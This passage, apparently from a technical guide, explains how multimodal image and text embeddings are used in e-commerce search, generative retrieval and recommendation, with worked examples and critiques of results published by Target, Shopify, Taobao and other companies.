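In *Beyond Text*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2026) tested similar stages separately at Target, an American retailer. They measured ranking quality with nDCG, which gives each product a gain of 2^grade - 1, gives less weight to lower positions, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. nDCG@1 uses only the first result. If that product has a grade of 2 and the best available product has a grade of 3, nDCG@1 is (4 - 1) / (8 - 1) = 0.43. "Desirability" grades come from clicks, additions to the basket and purchases, and "relevance" grades come from human judges.

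| Version of Target's model | Desirability, nDCG@1 | Relevance, nDCG@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 0.802 | 0.890 |
| + photographs | 0.824 | 0.907 |
| + fine-tuning on 4 million catalogue pairs | 0.825 | 0.908 |
| + matching queries with titles and photographs separately | 0.838 | 0.909 |
| + multiplying text and image features | 0.841 | 0.911 |

Fine-tuning on the catalogue, the equivalent of DoorDash's first stage, added only 0.001. One likely reason is that every version also trained on 20 million pairs of queries and products from Target's search logs, so the model learned the catalogue anyway. A shop with few search logs may gain more from the catalogue stage. Neither option needs much compute, since the whole programme took less than 18 hours on two Nvidia A100 chips.

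Adaptation matters even more for multimodal language models. In *Pekka*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one at Meta to give similar embeddings to products that shoppers clicked on in the same session. On a public set of Amazon queries, the model's nDCG@10 rose from 0.1 to 42.3 out of 100, compared with 24.5 for an unadapted CLIP. The starting score was so low partly because of how they extracted embeddings from the unadapted model. Their method probably made the embeddings of short queries nearly identical, so a model that does well on long captions can still fail on a two-word query.

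### Combining picture and text

Fusion combines image and text information into one embedding. Zhang and colleagues use it for products but not for queries, so Target can run the image encoder in advance and a live query needs only the text encoder. However, customers cannot search with a photograph.

The simplest part of their method is a weighted average:

fused embedding = α × text embedding + (1 - α) × image embedding

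A small network sets the weight α for each product. The average is 0.65, so text usually counts for more. Suppose two products have the following similarities to a query, and α is 0.65 for both.

| Product | Text | Image | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65×0.40 + 0.35×0.20 = 0.33 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65×0.35 + 0.35×0.50 = 0.40 |

Text alone ranks A first, and the combination ranks B first. Target saw a similar result for the query "small gift bag yellow". The text-only model returned small gift bags in red and navy, whose titles match most of the query. The model that also used photographs returned yellow ones, including a pack from the brand Blue Panda, whose name could easily mislead a text search.

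The search compares the query with the fused embedding by cosine similarity, which divides by the length of that embedding, a step the table leaves out. Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, so the division favours products whose picture and title disagree. In this example, B stays ahead unless its picture and title agree far more closely than A's. An engineer who averages embeddings should still check whether products with odd photographs rank too high.

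The network gives more weight to text for clothing and more to pictures for consumer electronics. Many garments look alike, so the title has to distinguish them. Clothing was also the only main category in which adding photographs did not improve relevance.

The other part of the method multiplies text features by image features. Suppose one number from the title measures "gift bag" and one from the photograph measures "yellow". A yellow gift bag has 1 and 1, a red gift bag 1 and 0, and a yellow lamp 0 and 1. Adding the numbers gives 2, 1 and 1, but multiplying them gives 1, 0 and 0, so only the product with both properties scores above zero. A plain neural network can imitate multiplication, but it has to learn to do so from the data.

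On desirability, the weighted average alone scored 0.838. Adding a plain network lowered this to 0.836, and adding multiplication raised it to 0.841. On relevance, the two additions tied at 0.911. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs for this comparison, so multiplication's advantage could be partly due to chance. A plain network without the weighted average scored 0.827, so the weighting matters more than the multiplication.

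Over the first 24 results, the model that combined photographs with text did better than the text-only model on 57.7% of queries and worse on 36.3%. Queries that named a colour, material or finish gained the most, and queries that named a brand gained less.

A small shop can start with a plain average. Elastic, a search software company, compared two of its own models on 5,000 items of clothing and footwear in *A picture is worth 1.5x the words*. The older, jina-clip-v2, has separate encoders for text and images, like CLIP. The newer, jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small, has twice as many parameters and also handles audio and video. The older model did better, probably because Elastic had built it specifically to match images with text.

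Averaging the image and text embeddings gave the best results with both models. With the older model, the right product came first about 1.5 times as often as with images alone. Text alone is the more useful baseline, and adding images to it helped only slightly for English queries. The share of queries with the right product in first place rose from 7.5% to 7.6%, or about five more queries. Images helped more when the query and the description were in different languages. For German queries on English descriptions, the share rose from 6.5% to 7.4%.

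Elastic sells the models and the search software, and it didn't test any competitor's models. It also used rules to generate the queries from the product data and counted only one product as correct for each, although the catalogue contained dozens of similar black T-shirts. The test is a good reason to try an older model before paying for a newer one, but it can't show which model would suit another shop.

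Many listings have several photographs. At Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, a second photograph may show the available colours or how a bracelet looks when worn. *Factorized Transport Alignment for Multimodal and Multiview E-commerce Representation Learning* (Chen, Lien and colleagues, 2026) uses these extra photographs, along with likely search queries that a language model wrote for each listing's title. Fusing all of this into one stored embedding raised recall@500 by 3.2 percentage points and added no work at search time.

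They report contradictory results on whether text or images matter more. In their table, removing images lowers recall by about 2 points and removing text lowers it by about 11, but they state the reverse in their prose. The table is more plausible, because in a separate comparison their text-only model came within 4 points of the one that also used images.

Other listings lack a usable photograph or title. *UniECS* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) handles this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with a shopping service, by telling the model which input is missing and setting that input's features to zero. Yan and colleagues randomly hide the picture or text of some products during training, so that the model learns to work with either one alone.

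### Finding the nearest vectors

An exact search compares the query with every product. Target has about 8 million products, each represented by 512 numbers, so one query would take about 4 billion multiplications. At Target's load of 2,000 queries a second, exact search would take about 8 trillion multiplications a second.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of this work but sometimes misses a close match. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a common method called HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbours and arranges the links in layers. The top layer has long links across the whole collection, and the bottom layer has short ones. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to whichever linked vector is closest to the query. When no link leads closer, it drops down a layer and continues with shorter steps. The search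 also keeps a list of promising candidates. A longer list finds more of the true nearest neighbours but takes more time.

Engineers measure the accuracy of an index by its recall, which here means the share of the true nearest vectors that it finds, not the share of relevant products. An index with perfect recall can still return the wrong products if the embeddings are poor. To find the cause of a bad result, an engineer can run the same query through an exact search. If the right product now appears, the problem is in the index; otherwise it is in the embeddings or the product data.

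A search index can meet its average recall target while many individual queries fall short. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) tested HNSW indexes tuned to an average recall of 0.99. Depending on the dataset, between 3.3% and 29.2% of test queries fell below that level. A shop should therefore check its worst queries as well as the average, because poor results may be concentrated in one part of the catalogue.

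Product catalogues change every day, so the search index needs regular updates. *Transformer-Empowered Multi-Modal Item Embedding for Enhanced Image Search in E-commerce* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the daily update at Shopee, a marketplace in Southeast Asia, Taiwan and Brazil. The system copies the embeddings of unchanged products, computes new ones for new or edited listings, and removes deleted products. Recall fell as updates accumulated, so Shopee periodically rebuilds its HNSW index from a separate table of embeddings. Target instead waits until enough products have changed, then re-encodes those products and swaps in new parts of the index. With this arrangement, 99% of its searches finish within 100 milliseconds on ordinary processors.

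### Generating the product's code

Generative retrieval replaces the vector search with a language model that reads the query and generates the semantic ID of a suitable product, one part at a time. Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*, use three-part IDs at Shopify, whose software runs online shops for millions of merchants. Each part is one of 8,192 values. They make the IDs by clustering product embeddings in three rounds, the method Zhou and colleagues used to balance WeMM's training data.

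The model must generate only codes that belong to real products. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which applies the method to web pages, describes the usual solution, a tree of all valid codes. As the model generates a code, the tree limits it to parts that can still lead to a real item. Deleting a code from the tree removes the item from all results at once. Adding items is harder because the model has to learn which queries they suit, and this can weaken what it learned about older items.

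The search also has to follow more than one path through the tree. Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.6 as the first part of the code and 40 a probability of 0.4. The most likely completion of 12 has a probability of 0.25, and the most likely completion of 40 has a probability of 0.8, so the complete codes have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.32. A search that keeps only the most likely first part never reaches the product with the higher probability. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial codes at each step. The number it keeps is called the beam size.

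Different products can share a code. At Shopify, there were about 30% as many distinct codes as products, or roughly three products per code. Kangaspunta and colleagues found that a neural method produced about twice as many distinct codes as clustering, but its search results scored lower (0.352 against 0.380 on a relevance measure based on a language model's grades). They suggest that a good code groups products that satisfy the same search.

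When several products share a code, Shopify's search shows the one with the best score for ratings, popularity, brand and shop sales. This is convenient for duplicate listings, but a new seller's product that shares a code with a bestseller will not appear this way, even if it fits the query better. Shopify also runs keyword and embedding searches, which may still find the product. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes a system at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, that reduces the problem by adding ordinary embeddings to the codes so that the model can separate similar products.

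To keep search fast, Shopify chose a model with 2.6 billion parameters, which answers 95% of requests within 30 milliseconds. A 14-billion-parameter model improved quality by an average of 4.9% but took 143 milliseconds. Shopify also has the model predict all three parts of the code at once, which roughly halves the typical response time but lowers the relevance score from 0.308 to 0.280. A small ranking model that reorders 250 candidates then raises the score to 0.337. On its own, the generative system is about as good as Shopify's existing combination of search models.

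The codes should stay the same once the model has learned them. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't Rewrite the SID Map*, using 67 days of search logs from Alibaba, where the last part of each code reflects how well a product sells. When they updated the codes, the share of searches that found the right product fell by 42% to 62% with a beam size of 1, but by only 8% to 11% with a beam size of 1,000, because the model could find the product by another path. A test with a very wide beam can therefore hide most of this drop. The best policy was to keep the old codes, add codes for new products and continue training the existing model.

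One argument for generative retrieval is that a single embedding cannot represent every possible combination of relevant items. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) used a synthetic text collection built to expose this limit. Embedding models had a recall@2 below 3%, compared with 92% and 99% for two generative methods. But keyword search reached 86%, so a shop could solve much of this problem by keeping its keyword index.

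The more practical advantage is flexibility. *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the Taobao system. A customer can photograph a shirt and ask for shorts to match it, or photograph sandals and ask for the women's version. One model takes the photograph and the request and generates the codes of suitable products, whereas the older system first had to classify the request and send it to a specialised search. The table shows the share of top-ten results that an automatic judge rated excellent.

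| Request | Older system | PailitaoMMSearch2.0, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Something similar | 54.1% | 50.5% |
| The same with a change | 50.1% | 40.6% |
| Something to match | 44.2% | 74.3% |
| Average response time | 780 ms | 278 ms |

The new system is faster and much better at finding matching items, but it is worse at the other two tasks. On this evidence, a shop whose customers mostly want the product in the photograph would have little reason to switch.

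### Finding the errors

It helps to sort search mistakes by type, because a single score gives little idea of what to repair. One common mistake is returning the right product in the wrong colour or variant, as with the gift bags. When Yan and colleagues tried to predict products' colour labels from their embeddings, even the best encoder they tested was right only 23% of the time. Some of these errors come from the labels, since sellers disagree about navy and black, and a striped shirt gets only one colour. Training on clicks may add to the problem, because people browsing often click on the same item in several colours.

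A shop can test how well its search handles colour and size by collecting queries that name one and counting how many of the first ten results match. If the catalogue records these properties reliably, a filter is safer than an embedding. Elastic found that images added almost nothing to searches for a fabric. Queries with negation, such as "dress without sleeves", need their own test.

Another mistake is returning an accessory instead of the product. For "instant pot", a brand of electric cooker, Target's text-only model returned cookbooks, whose titles matched the query. The photographs allowed the combined model to return cookers. Liu and Lopez Ramos identify such errors with four labels: exact, substitute, complement and irrelevant. For someone who wants a phone, a similar phone is a substitute and a case is a complement. With a yes-or-no label, the case and a kettle would count as equally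 wrong.

Searching by image alone can also return the wrong products. When a customer at Shopee searched with a picture of dental floss, the image-only model returned battery chargers and cotton swabs in similar packaging. A picture of a soda can returned a plastic bottle and a necklace, because the sellers had photographed them beside a can to show their size. Adding the product title to the embedding helped with both problems. Shopee pays people to check the first five results for a sample of photographs and mark each result as the same product, a similar one or a different one.

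These labels can conflict with purchase data. When Liu and Lopez Ramos trained their text encoders and fusion network together, exact matches rose from 52.7% to 54.0% of the results and irrelevant ones fell from 13.6% to 11.9%. But the share of purchased products among the first 100 results fell from 78.1% to 73.3%.

Purchase data may underrate a new model, since customers could only buy what the old search showed them. If the new model returns a better product that the old search never displayed, that result counts as a mistake. But relevance labels ignore some of the reasons people buy things, such as price. A sensible approach is to use relevance labels to find faults and a live test to decide whether to launch.

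### What live tests can establish

Alibaba tested PailitaoMMSearch2.0 on about 10% of the traffic in Pailitao's "Multimodal Search" for about 14 days. Transactions rose by 27.04% and sales value by 8.94%. The average transaction was therefore worth about 14% less, so the number of transactions alone would overstate the improvement.

Other companies report smaller effects on sales. *Efficient Generative Retrieval for E-commerce Search with Semantic Cluster IDs* (2026) describes a test at Tmall, another Alibaba marketplace.

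| System | Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| PailitaoMMSearch2.0 | New generative search for photographs with requests | Sales value +8.94% |
| Kuaishou, UniECS | New embedding for image search | Revenue +8.33% |
| Shopee | Titles and several photographs in image search | Orders per user +4.23% |
| Tmall, Zhu and colleagues | Old codes kept, new products added, training continued | Sales value +1.16% |
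| Tmall, *Efficient Generative Retrieval* | Generative retrieval with new product codes | Sales value +1.15% |

Random assignment makes these results stronger evidence than a comparison of sales before and after a launch. A holiday or a price cut affects both groups, so a statistically significant difference is good evidence that the new system caused it. The result applies to that company's customers during that period, and is relative to the company's previous system.

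The improvement a company reports from a new model depends heavily on how good its search engine already was. An ordinary model can produce a larger gain over a weak engine than a better model does over a strong one.

A percentage increase also depends on where the company measured it. If photo search accounts for 2% of a shop's transactions, a 27% increase there adds about 0.5% to the shop's total, and possibly less, because some customers would have found the same product through the ordinary search box.

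A retrieval method's share of purchases is even easier to misread. At Tmall, generative retrieval had found 72.63% of the products that customers bought through search, but it raised sales value by only 1.15% in the A/B test. The share includes products that other search methods also found, and customers would probably have bought most of those anyway.

A test of a complete system can't show which part of it helped. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result, since their new system changed the model, its training data and the way it selects products all at once. *EGR* (2026) describes a more informative test, run on advertisements at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap added a new retrieval method but kept the total number of candidates and all later ranking steps the same, so the 2.91% rise in the conversion rate came from better candidates rather than more of them. Snap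 didn't publish the underlying rates, so readers can't calculate how many extra purchases this represents.

Companies also choose which tests to publish and rarely write papers about failed launches, so the published gains are likely to be higher than a typical shop would get from the same method. Two weeks is too short to learn whether customers keep using a new feature after the novelty wears off. A shop can check this by keeping a small random group of customers on the old system for several months after launch.

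## Using the vectors in recommendation and advertising

A recommender has to choose items for someone who may not have typed a query, so it relies on what people have clicked on and bought. The classic design gives every user and item an ID number and learns an embedding for each number from clicks alone. These ID embeddings start out random. If a customer sees a tent and a kettle and clicks only on the tent, training moves the customer's embedding towards the tent's and away from the kettle's. When many people who buy the tent also buy a certain stove, the tent and the stove end up with similar embeddings, even though the model has no information about what either product is.

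This method works poorly for new items. Suppose the customer's embedding is (2, 1), the tent's is (3, 0) and the kettle's is (0, 2). The dot products with the customer's embedding are 6 for the tent and 2 for the kettle, so the tent ranks first. A second tent that went on sale this morning still has an embedding of small random numbers, say (0.1, -0.1), and scores 0.1. The recommender shows it to almost nobody, and its embedding cannot improve without clicks.

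An embedding of the picture and text needs no clicks, and the simplest way to use it is to add a second term to the score:

score = user embedding · item embedding + *w* × content similarity to the user's past items

If *w* is 5, a similarity of 0.8 raises the new tent's score to 4.1, while a similarity of 0.1 raises the kettle's to 2.5. *Deciding When to Rely on Visual Information* (2026) describes a model that learns how much to rely on each item's picture. Pictures were most useful where there were few clicks to learn from. But the model often set the wrong weight for items that looked unusual and had few clicks, a group that includes many new products.

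Online advertising depends on the same kind of prediction. A click model estimates how likely a customer is to click on each advertisement, and the platform uses these estimates to decide which ones to show.

### Weighting a customer's history at Taobao

*MOON Embedding* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the embeddings behind search advertising at Taobao. The fifth version of MOON adapts a 4-billion-parameter multimodal language model that Alibaba had already trained on product data. The team first trained it on 2.6 billion pairs drawn from customer behaviour. Each pair matched a search, made with text, a photograph or a product, to an item the customer then clicked on, saved, added to the basket or bought.

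The next stage used only purchases, which show a good match to the search more reliably than clicks do. Fu and colleagues cut several billion pairs to about 600 million. For each purchased item, they kept only the search that earlier models had scored as least similar to it. This stops bestsellers from dominating the data and keeps the hardest examples, but it favours purchases that had little to do with the search. They then merged the colours and sizes of each product, so that training would not treat the blue version as a wrong answer for the red one. Finally, they matched the mix of categories to what Taobao's customers see and dropped pairs whose text was too vague.

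The click model uses these embeddings to decide which parts of a customer's history matter for each candidate. It computes the cosine similarity between the candidate and every past item, rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines the past items' ID embeddings:

history summary = sum of (weight × ID embedding) over all past items

In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the history contains the same product as the candidate, with a similarity of 0.85, and two lookalikes, with similarities of 0.73 and 0.69. With these raw scores, the two lookalikes together would count for more (1.42) than the identical product. Rescaling changes the scores to 0.35, 0.15 and 0.13, so the identical product counts for more than both lookalikes together (0.28).

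This arrangement suits new products because the candidate needs only a picture and a title. The past items' ID embeddings already contain what the model learned from other customers' clicks.

### The exchange rate

Since the encoder and the click model train separately, the encoder's developers need a measure of their own to improve. A better score on that measure is useful only if it leads to better click predictions. Fu and colleagues therefore define an exchange rate:

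exchange rate = change in the click model's AUROC / change in the encoder's score

AUROC here compares clicked items with unclicked ones. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a 1% rise in the encoder's score brings a 0.1% rise in AUROC, and they state the exchange rate as 1.0. By their definition, it should be 0.1 / 1 = 0.1.

The slip makes one of their results hard to interpret. They report that the exchange rate rose from 0.0 to 1.0 as they lengthened the customer history from 100 items to 3,000. At 3,000 items, one extra point for the encoder raised AUROC by either a full point or a tenth of a point, depending on which scale they used. The smaller value is more plausible, because Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Native Multimodal Representation Learning for Click-Through Rate Prediction in E-Commerce Scenarios*, treat a rise of 0.1 points in a similar measure as convincing at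 Taobao's scale. On either scale, the zero means that a better encoder did not improve click prediction when the history held only 100 items.

Fu and colleagues chose image-search recall as the encoder's target because its exchange rate was positive in every industry they examined, including those where function matters more than looks. To measure recall, they searched with 5,000 photographs, each paired with about 200 products that people had labelled as relevant or irrelevant. MOON scored 95.1% for the first result and 90.8% for the first 50.

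Fu and colleagues call their measure recall but define it as the share of returned products that are relevant, which is normally called precision. True recall cannot fall as the list gets longer. A company that wants to copy the method should use the same formula and check the exchange rate on several of its own past encoders, because the link between image search and clicks may differ for its products.

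### How large the gains are

MOON raised the click-through rate of Taobao's search advertisements by 20.00% in online tests. Fu and colleagues report this as the total gain from the whole project, which went through five versions between May 2023 and June 2025, and do not give a figure for each version. If all five had contributed equally, each would have raised the rate by about 3.7% over the version before. The developers also kept changing how the click model used the embeddings, so better embeddings were not the only cause of the gain.

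The gain was 34.80% for new products and 35.74% for fashion, which fits the idea that content helps most when products have few clicks or their appearance matters.

Later results from other parts of Taobao are much smaller.

| Change | Where | Clicks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOON, five versions | Search advertising | Click-through rate +20.00% | Not reported |
| Yi and colleagues, new training method | Display advertising | Click-through rate +1.5% | Advertising revenue per thousand views +0.5% |
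| FineSID, seven-day test | Main search | Clicks +0.21% | Sales value +0.85% |

*Progressive Learning from Content to Relevance to Personalization for CTR Prediction* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents FineSID, which describes each picture with 30 short codes, one for the whole image and the rest for progressively smaller parts. The click-prediction model treats these codes like ID numbers. In offline tests, FineSID raised AUROC by 0.25 points overall and by 0.38 points for items with fewer than 1,000 views that day. Without the picture and text codes, the overall gain fell to 0.03 points, and the result for rarely viewed items was slightly worse than the baseline.

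A company whose click model already uses good content embeddings should expect something closer to the last two rows.

### Training the encoder separately or with the click model

The alternative to MOON's approach is to train the encoder and the click model together, so that every click or missed click adjusts both. The encoder can then learn the details that predict clicks instead of a general idea of similarity. EM3, a 2024 system with a small encoder, works this way.

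Fu and colleagues tried training the click model and the encoder jointly, then gave it up. They argue that the two learn at different speeds. The click model's ID embeddings often need only one pass through the data and depend on recent clicks, whereas the encoder needs many more steps and can learn from older data. They add that the click model improves through better combinations of features and the encoder through better network design. The click model also represents people's interests, while the encoder represents the content of a picture or text. These reasons are plausible, but they come from the team's experience, not a controlled comparison.

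In Taobao's display advertising, Yi and colleagues compared freezing a strong CLIP-type encoder, which Taobao already used, with training it together with the click model. They used 1.9 billion examples from 84 million users over one week. Joint training made click prediction worse.

Yi and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller benchmark, where they could try more settings. They computed AUROC within groups and averaged the results. The frozen encoder scored 0.6154. Joint training scored 0.6139 when it covered only the candidate items and 0.6124 when it also covered the customers' past items. They then tried three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters, at three learning rates each. The best of the nine combinations scored 0.6151, still just below the frozen encoder.

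They attribute the failure to the many reasons people click that have nothing to do with the picture or title. A customer may be comparing prices, clicking on whatever is at the top of the page, or clicking by accident. Customers may also skip a suitable item because they are bored with similar ones. The average similarity between a candidate and the customer's past items predicted clicks with an AUROC of 0.541, barely better than guessing.

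Misleading clicks do more damage to an encoder than to ID embeddings. Each ID embedding belongs to one item, so a stray click on a kettle mostly affects that kettle's embedding. An encoder uses the same parameters for every item, so the click also changes the embeddings of tents and shoes. Yi and colleagues compared the directions in which successive batches of data would have moved the encoder's parameters. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.849 in ordinary contrastive training but 0.006 in joint training, which means that in joint training the direction for one batch was almost useless for predicting the next.

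Joint training also takes much more memory and time, because the encoder must process the pictures and titles of the past items as well as the candidate's. With 50 past items per example, memory use rose from 3.4 GB to 84.6 GB and each training step took seven times as long.

The study is good evidence against joint training for a shop that already has a strong encoder. Joint training might still help a shop with a weak encoder, since the encoder could learn something about the products even from noisy clicks.

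Yi and colleagues found a way to use clicks while keeping the encoder frozen. They trained a small table of corrections, one for each part of an item's semantic ID, to predict clicks better. They then searched for cases where the encoder scored two past items almost equally against a candidate item, but the corrected model scored one clearly higher. In one example, the encoder ranked a garment with the candidate's neckline higher, while the corrected model ranked one with the candidate's stripes higher. Human judges agreed with the corrected model in 85% of a sample of 1,000 cases where its two scores differed clearly, and in 42% of cases where they differed slightly.

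The team used 30 million of the confident cases to train the encoder with this loss:

loss = max(0, 0.1 - (similarity of the preferred item - similarity of the other item))

If the preferred item has a similarity of 0.70 and the other item has 0.72, the loss is 0.12. The loss falls to zero once the preferred item leads by 0.1. The team also kept the original contrastive loss so that the encoder would not lose what it had learned. This method produced the 1.5% gain in the table.

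The two Taobao teams' approaches are more alike than the labels "separate" and "joint" suggest. Both teams select examples of customer behaviour, then train the encoder on them.

### Whether recommenders use the content at all

A recommender may take in pictures and text but make little use of them. Researchers can test this by replacing both with noise and retraining the model. If accuracy stays the same, the pictures and text were not improving it.

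Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, did this with 14 recommenders on three Amazon datasets. Most models did much worse without real content, typically losing between 20% and over 60% of their ranking score, but three hardly changed. The table shows the change in nDCG@10 on baby products for those three and for LGMRec, one of the models that did use the content.

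| Model | No text or pictures | No text | No pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGMRec | -31.7% | -18.4% | -4.9% |
| SLMRec | -1.5% | +0.7% | -1.8% |
| BM3 | +2.9% | -1.8% | +0.4% |
| VBPR | +6.2% | -0.5% | +5.2% |

Removing the text hurt performance for most of the 14 models, while removing the pictures made little difference. But removing both from LGMRec reduced its performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Text and pictures partly substitute for each other, so removing only the pictures can make them look less useful than they are.

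A second study found even weaker evidence that content helps. In *Does Multimodality Improve Recommender Systems as Expected?*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 19 multimodal recommenders with simple methods that only match users or items with similar histories. Ten of the 19 had a higher recall@10 than the best simple method on Amazon baby products, but only one did on short videos. The researchers also tested each model without text, pictures or both, and only 3 of the 19 did best on short videos with both included. Content helped more for users and items with few interactions. Text was generally more useful in shops, and pictures for short videos.

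How much a recommender gains from image features can depend on the quality of the embeddings. *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (Pomo, Attimonelli and colleagues, 2025) compared real image features with noise in four recommenders. Three clearly did better with the real features, including VBPR, which had made no use of its content in Ye and colleagues' test. The two teams used different versions of the Amazon data and tuned the models differently, so VBPR's result seems to depend on the setup. BM3 again gained little from features made by ResNet-50, the older image classifier. But when Pomo and colleagues gave it embeddings from a multimodal language model that had described each picture, its recall@20 on clothing rose from 4.09% to 4.68%. Similarly, multimodal features brought no significant benefit at Taobao until the MOON team improved the embeddings.

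In *Teach Multimodal Recommendation Model to See via Personalized Visual Extraction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer two explanations for why recommendation models neglect pictures. General-purpose encoders often focus on whatever fills the photograph, such as a pet in the background of a photograph of a beauty product. Text also dominates training, because a title states directly what the product is. A model trained only on pictures did much better than one trained on both and then used without text, so the pictures contained useful information that the combined model had not learned to use. Li and colleagues improved the results by strengthening the training signal for pictures and having a language model rewrite the instructions that tell the image encoder what to look for.

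Hiding content from a finished model measures how much that model depends on it, whereas retraining without the content tests whether another model could do without it. In *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026), one recommender kept 40% to 73% of its accuracy without text and 67% to 89% without pictures, depending on the type of product. Training with some of the content missing raised these ranges to 79% to 97% without text and 87% to 96% without pictures. It did not lower the recommender's best accuracy when all the content was present, so it is a sensible precaution for a marketplace where many listings lack a good photograph.

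Images improve recommendations more for some products than for others. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) tested multimodal language models as recommenders and found that images added little consistent value beyond the titles of Amazon products. They helped considerably more on Prime Video, probably because cover art shows a film's style or tone and the title often gives little idea of either. *Multimodal Generative Recommendation for Fusing Semantic and Collaborative Signals* (2026) measured a model's accuracy with every combination of inputs and found that text and images each made a meaningful contribution.

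Some recommenders learn separate weights for each user, on the theory that some people choose by looks and others by description. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six such methods on the same recommender. On three short-video collections, adding content with the same weights for everyone raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 1.9, 3.6 and 3.5 percentage points. Personal weights brought no consistent further gain.

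One of these methods, which gives each user personal weights, was 0.69 points less accurate than the model with shared weights. When Zheng and colleagues gave each user someone else's weights, its accuracy fell by 4.64 points, which could be mistaken for evidence that personal weights help. It fell because the rest of the model had come to depend on the personal weights without gaining anything from them. A developer should therefore compare a complicated method with the best simple one, and not only with a damaged version of itself.

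These academic tests probably understate what content can do for new items. Ye and colleagues used data with at least five interactions per user and item, and Pomo and colleagues required five or ten. Both exclude products nobody has bought yet, for which ID embeddings are useless. A shop can run its own test by giving each product another product's content embedding, retraining the recommender, and measuring how much the recommendations worsen for new and established items separately.

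### How recommendations go wrong

An embedding becomes stale when a seller changes the listing and the system keeps the old vector. If a seller replaces a photograph of a red coat with one of a blue coat, the recommender continues to show the listing to people who like red. In earlier versions of MOON, a new or changed embedding could take up to a day to reach the click model. Taobao cut the delay to seconds by immediately encoding changed listings and adding the new embeddings to the index, instead of waiting for a daily rebuild.

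A new encoder makes every stored embedding stale. The old and new vectors belong to different spaces, so comparing them is meaningless, and Taobao takes days to replace billions of vectors. Fu and colleagues therefore record which embedding version goes with each saved version of the click model. A shop can find stale vectors by re-encoding a random sample of listings each day and comparing the results with the stored vectors.

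Favouring items that resemble a customer's history naturally leads to near-identical recommendations. Yi and colleagues show two candidates that closely resembled what the customers had clicked on before, with average similarities of 0.886 and 0.875. Content similarity alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but one customer clicked and the other did not, perhaps because of fatigue with similar items.

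A common remedy is to choose the items one at a time, subtracting from each candidate's score a penalty for its similarity to those already on the page. Suppose a kettle is in first place, and the next candidates are another kettle, with a score of 0.88 and a similarity to the first of 0.95, and a toaster, with a score of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.30. If the penalty is 0.3 times the similarity, the second kettle falls to 0.595 and the toaster to 0.61, so the toaster comes next. The penalty should be weaker for someone who is still comparing kettles than for someone who has just bought one. *Beyond Relevance* points out that a page can be diverse in category without being visually diverse, so counting categories is not enough to check the result.

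Click models can also favour eye-catching pictures over useful ones. Yang and colleagues tested how well FineSID chooses between pictures of the same product, and estimated that its choices would raise the click-through rate by 0.75% over the baseline. That is helpful if the chosen picture shows the product more clearly. But suppose one picture gets 500 clicks from 10,000 views and 2% of the people who click buy the product, while a plainer one gets 400 clicks and 3% buy. The first picture leads to 10 sales and the second to 12, but a model that learns only from clicks will rank the first higher. Sellers then have a reason to make their pictures more striking, even if they aren't trying to deceive the model.

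In the Taobao tests, clicks and money rose by different percentages. In the FineSID test, sales value rose by more than clicks, so sales value per click rose by about 0.6%. In Yi and colleagues' test, the click-through rate rose by more than advertising revenue, so Taobao's revenue per click fell by about 1%. A shop that lets a model choose pictures should therefore count purchases and returns for each picture as well as clicks.

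## Testing what the vectors miss

A search engine can have good average recall and still return a blue mug with a red lid to someone who asked for a red mug with a blue lid. Few queries depend on such details, so the average barely changes when the model gets them wrong. A tester has to look for each kind of error separately, using ordinary photographs and queries. The basic method is to find two pictures that differ in one respect, write a text for each, and check whether the model matches each text to the right picture.

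### Word order and attributes

Winoground, a 2022 benchmark, has 400 such examples. Each has two pictures and two captions, and only two of the four picture-caption pairings are correct, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains. Both captions use the same words in a different order. Suppose a model gives the two mugs these similarities.

| Text | Photograph of the red mug with a blue lid | Photograph of the blue mug with a red lid |
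|---|---|---|
| "red mug with a blue lid" | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| "blue mug with a red lid" | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The model picks the right text for each photograph, but the second photograph scores higher for both texts, so a customer who wants the first mug sees the second one first. To pass a Winoground example, a model must score both correct image-caption pairs above both wrong ones. Random scores pass one example in six. CLIP passed only 8%, compared with about 86% for people. A model can do worse than chance because one image often outscores the other for both captions, as with the mugs.

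Some of these failures have other causes. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that a model may overlook a small or blurred object. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) therefore built ARO, a larger and more targeted benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. In its main tests, a model sees one picture and chooses between two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right 62% of the time when the captions swapped attributes, 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, compared with 50% for guessing.

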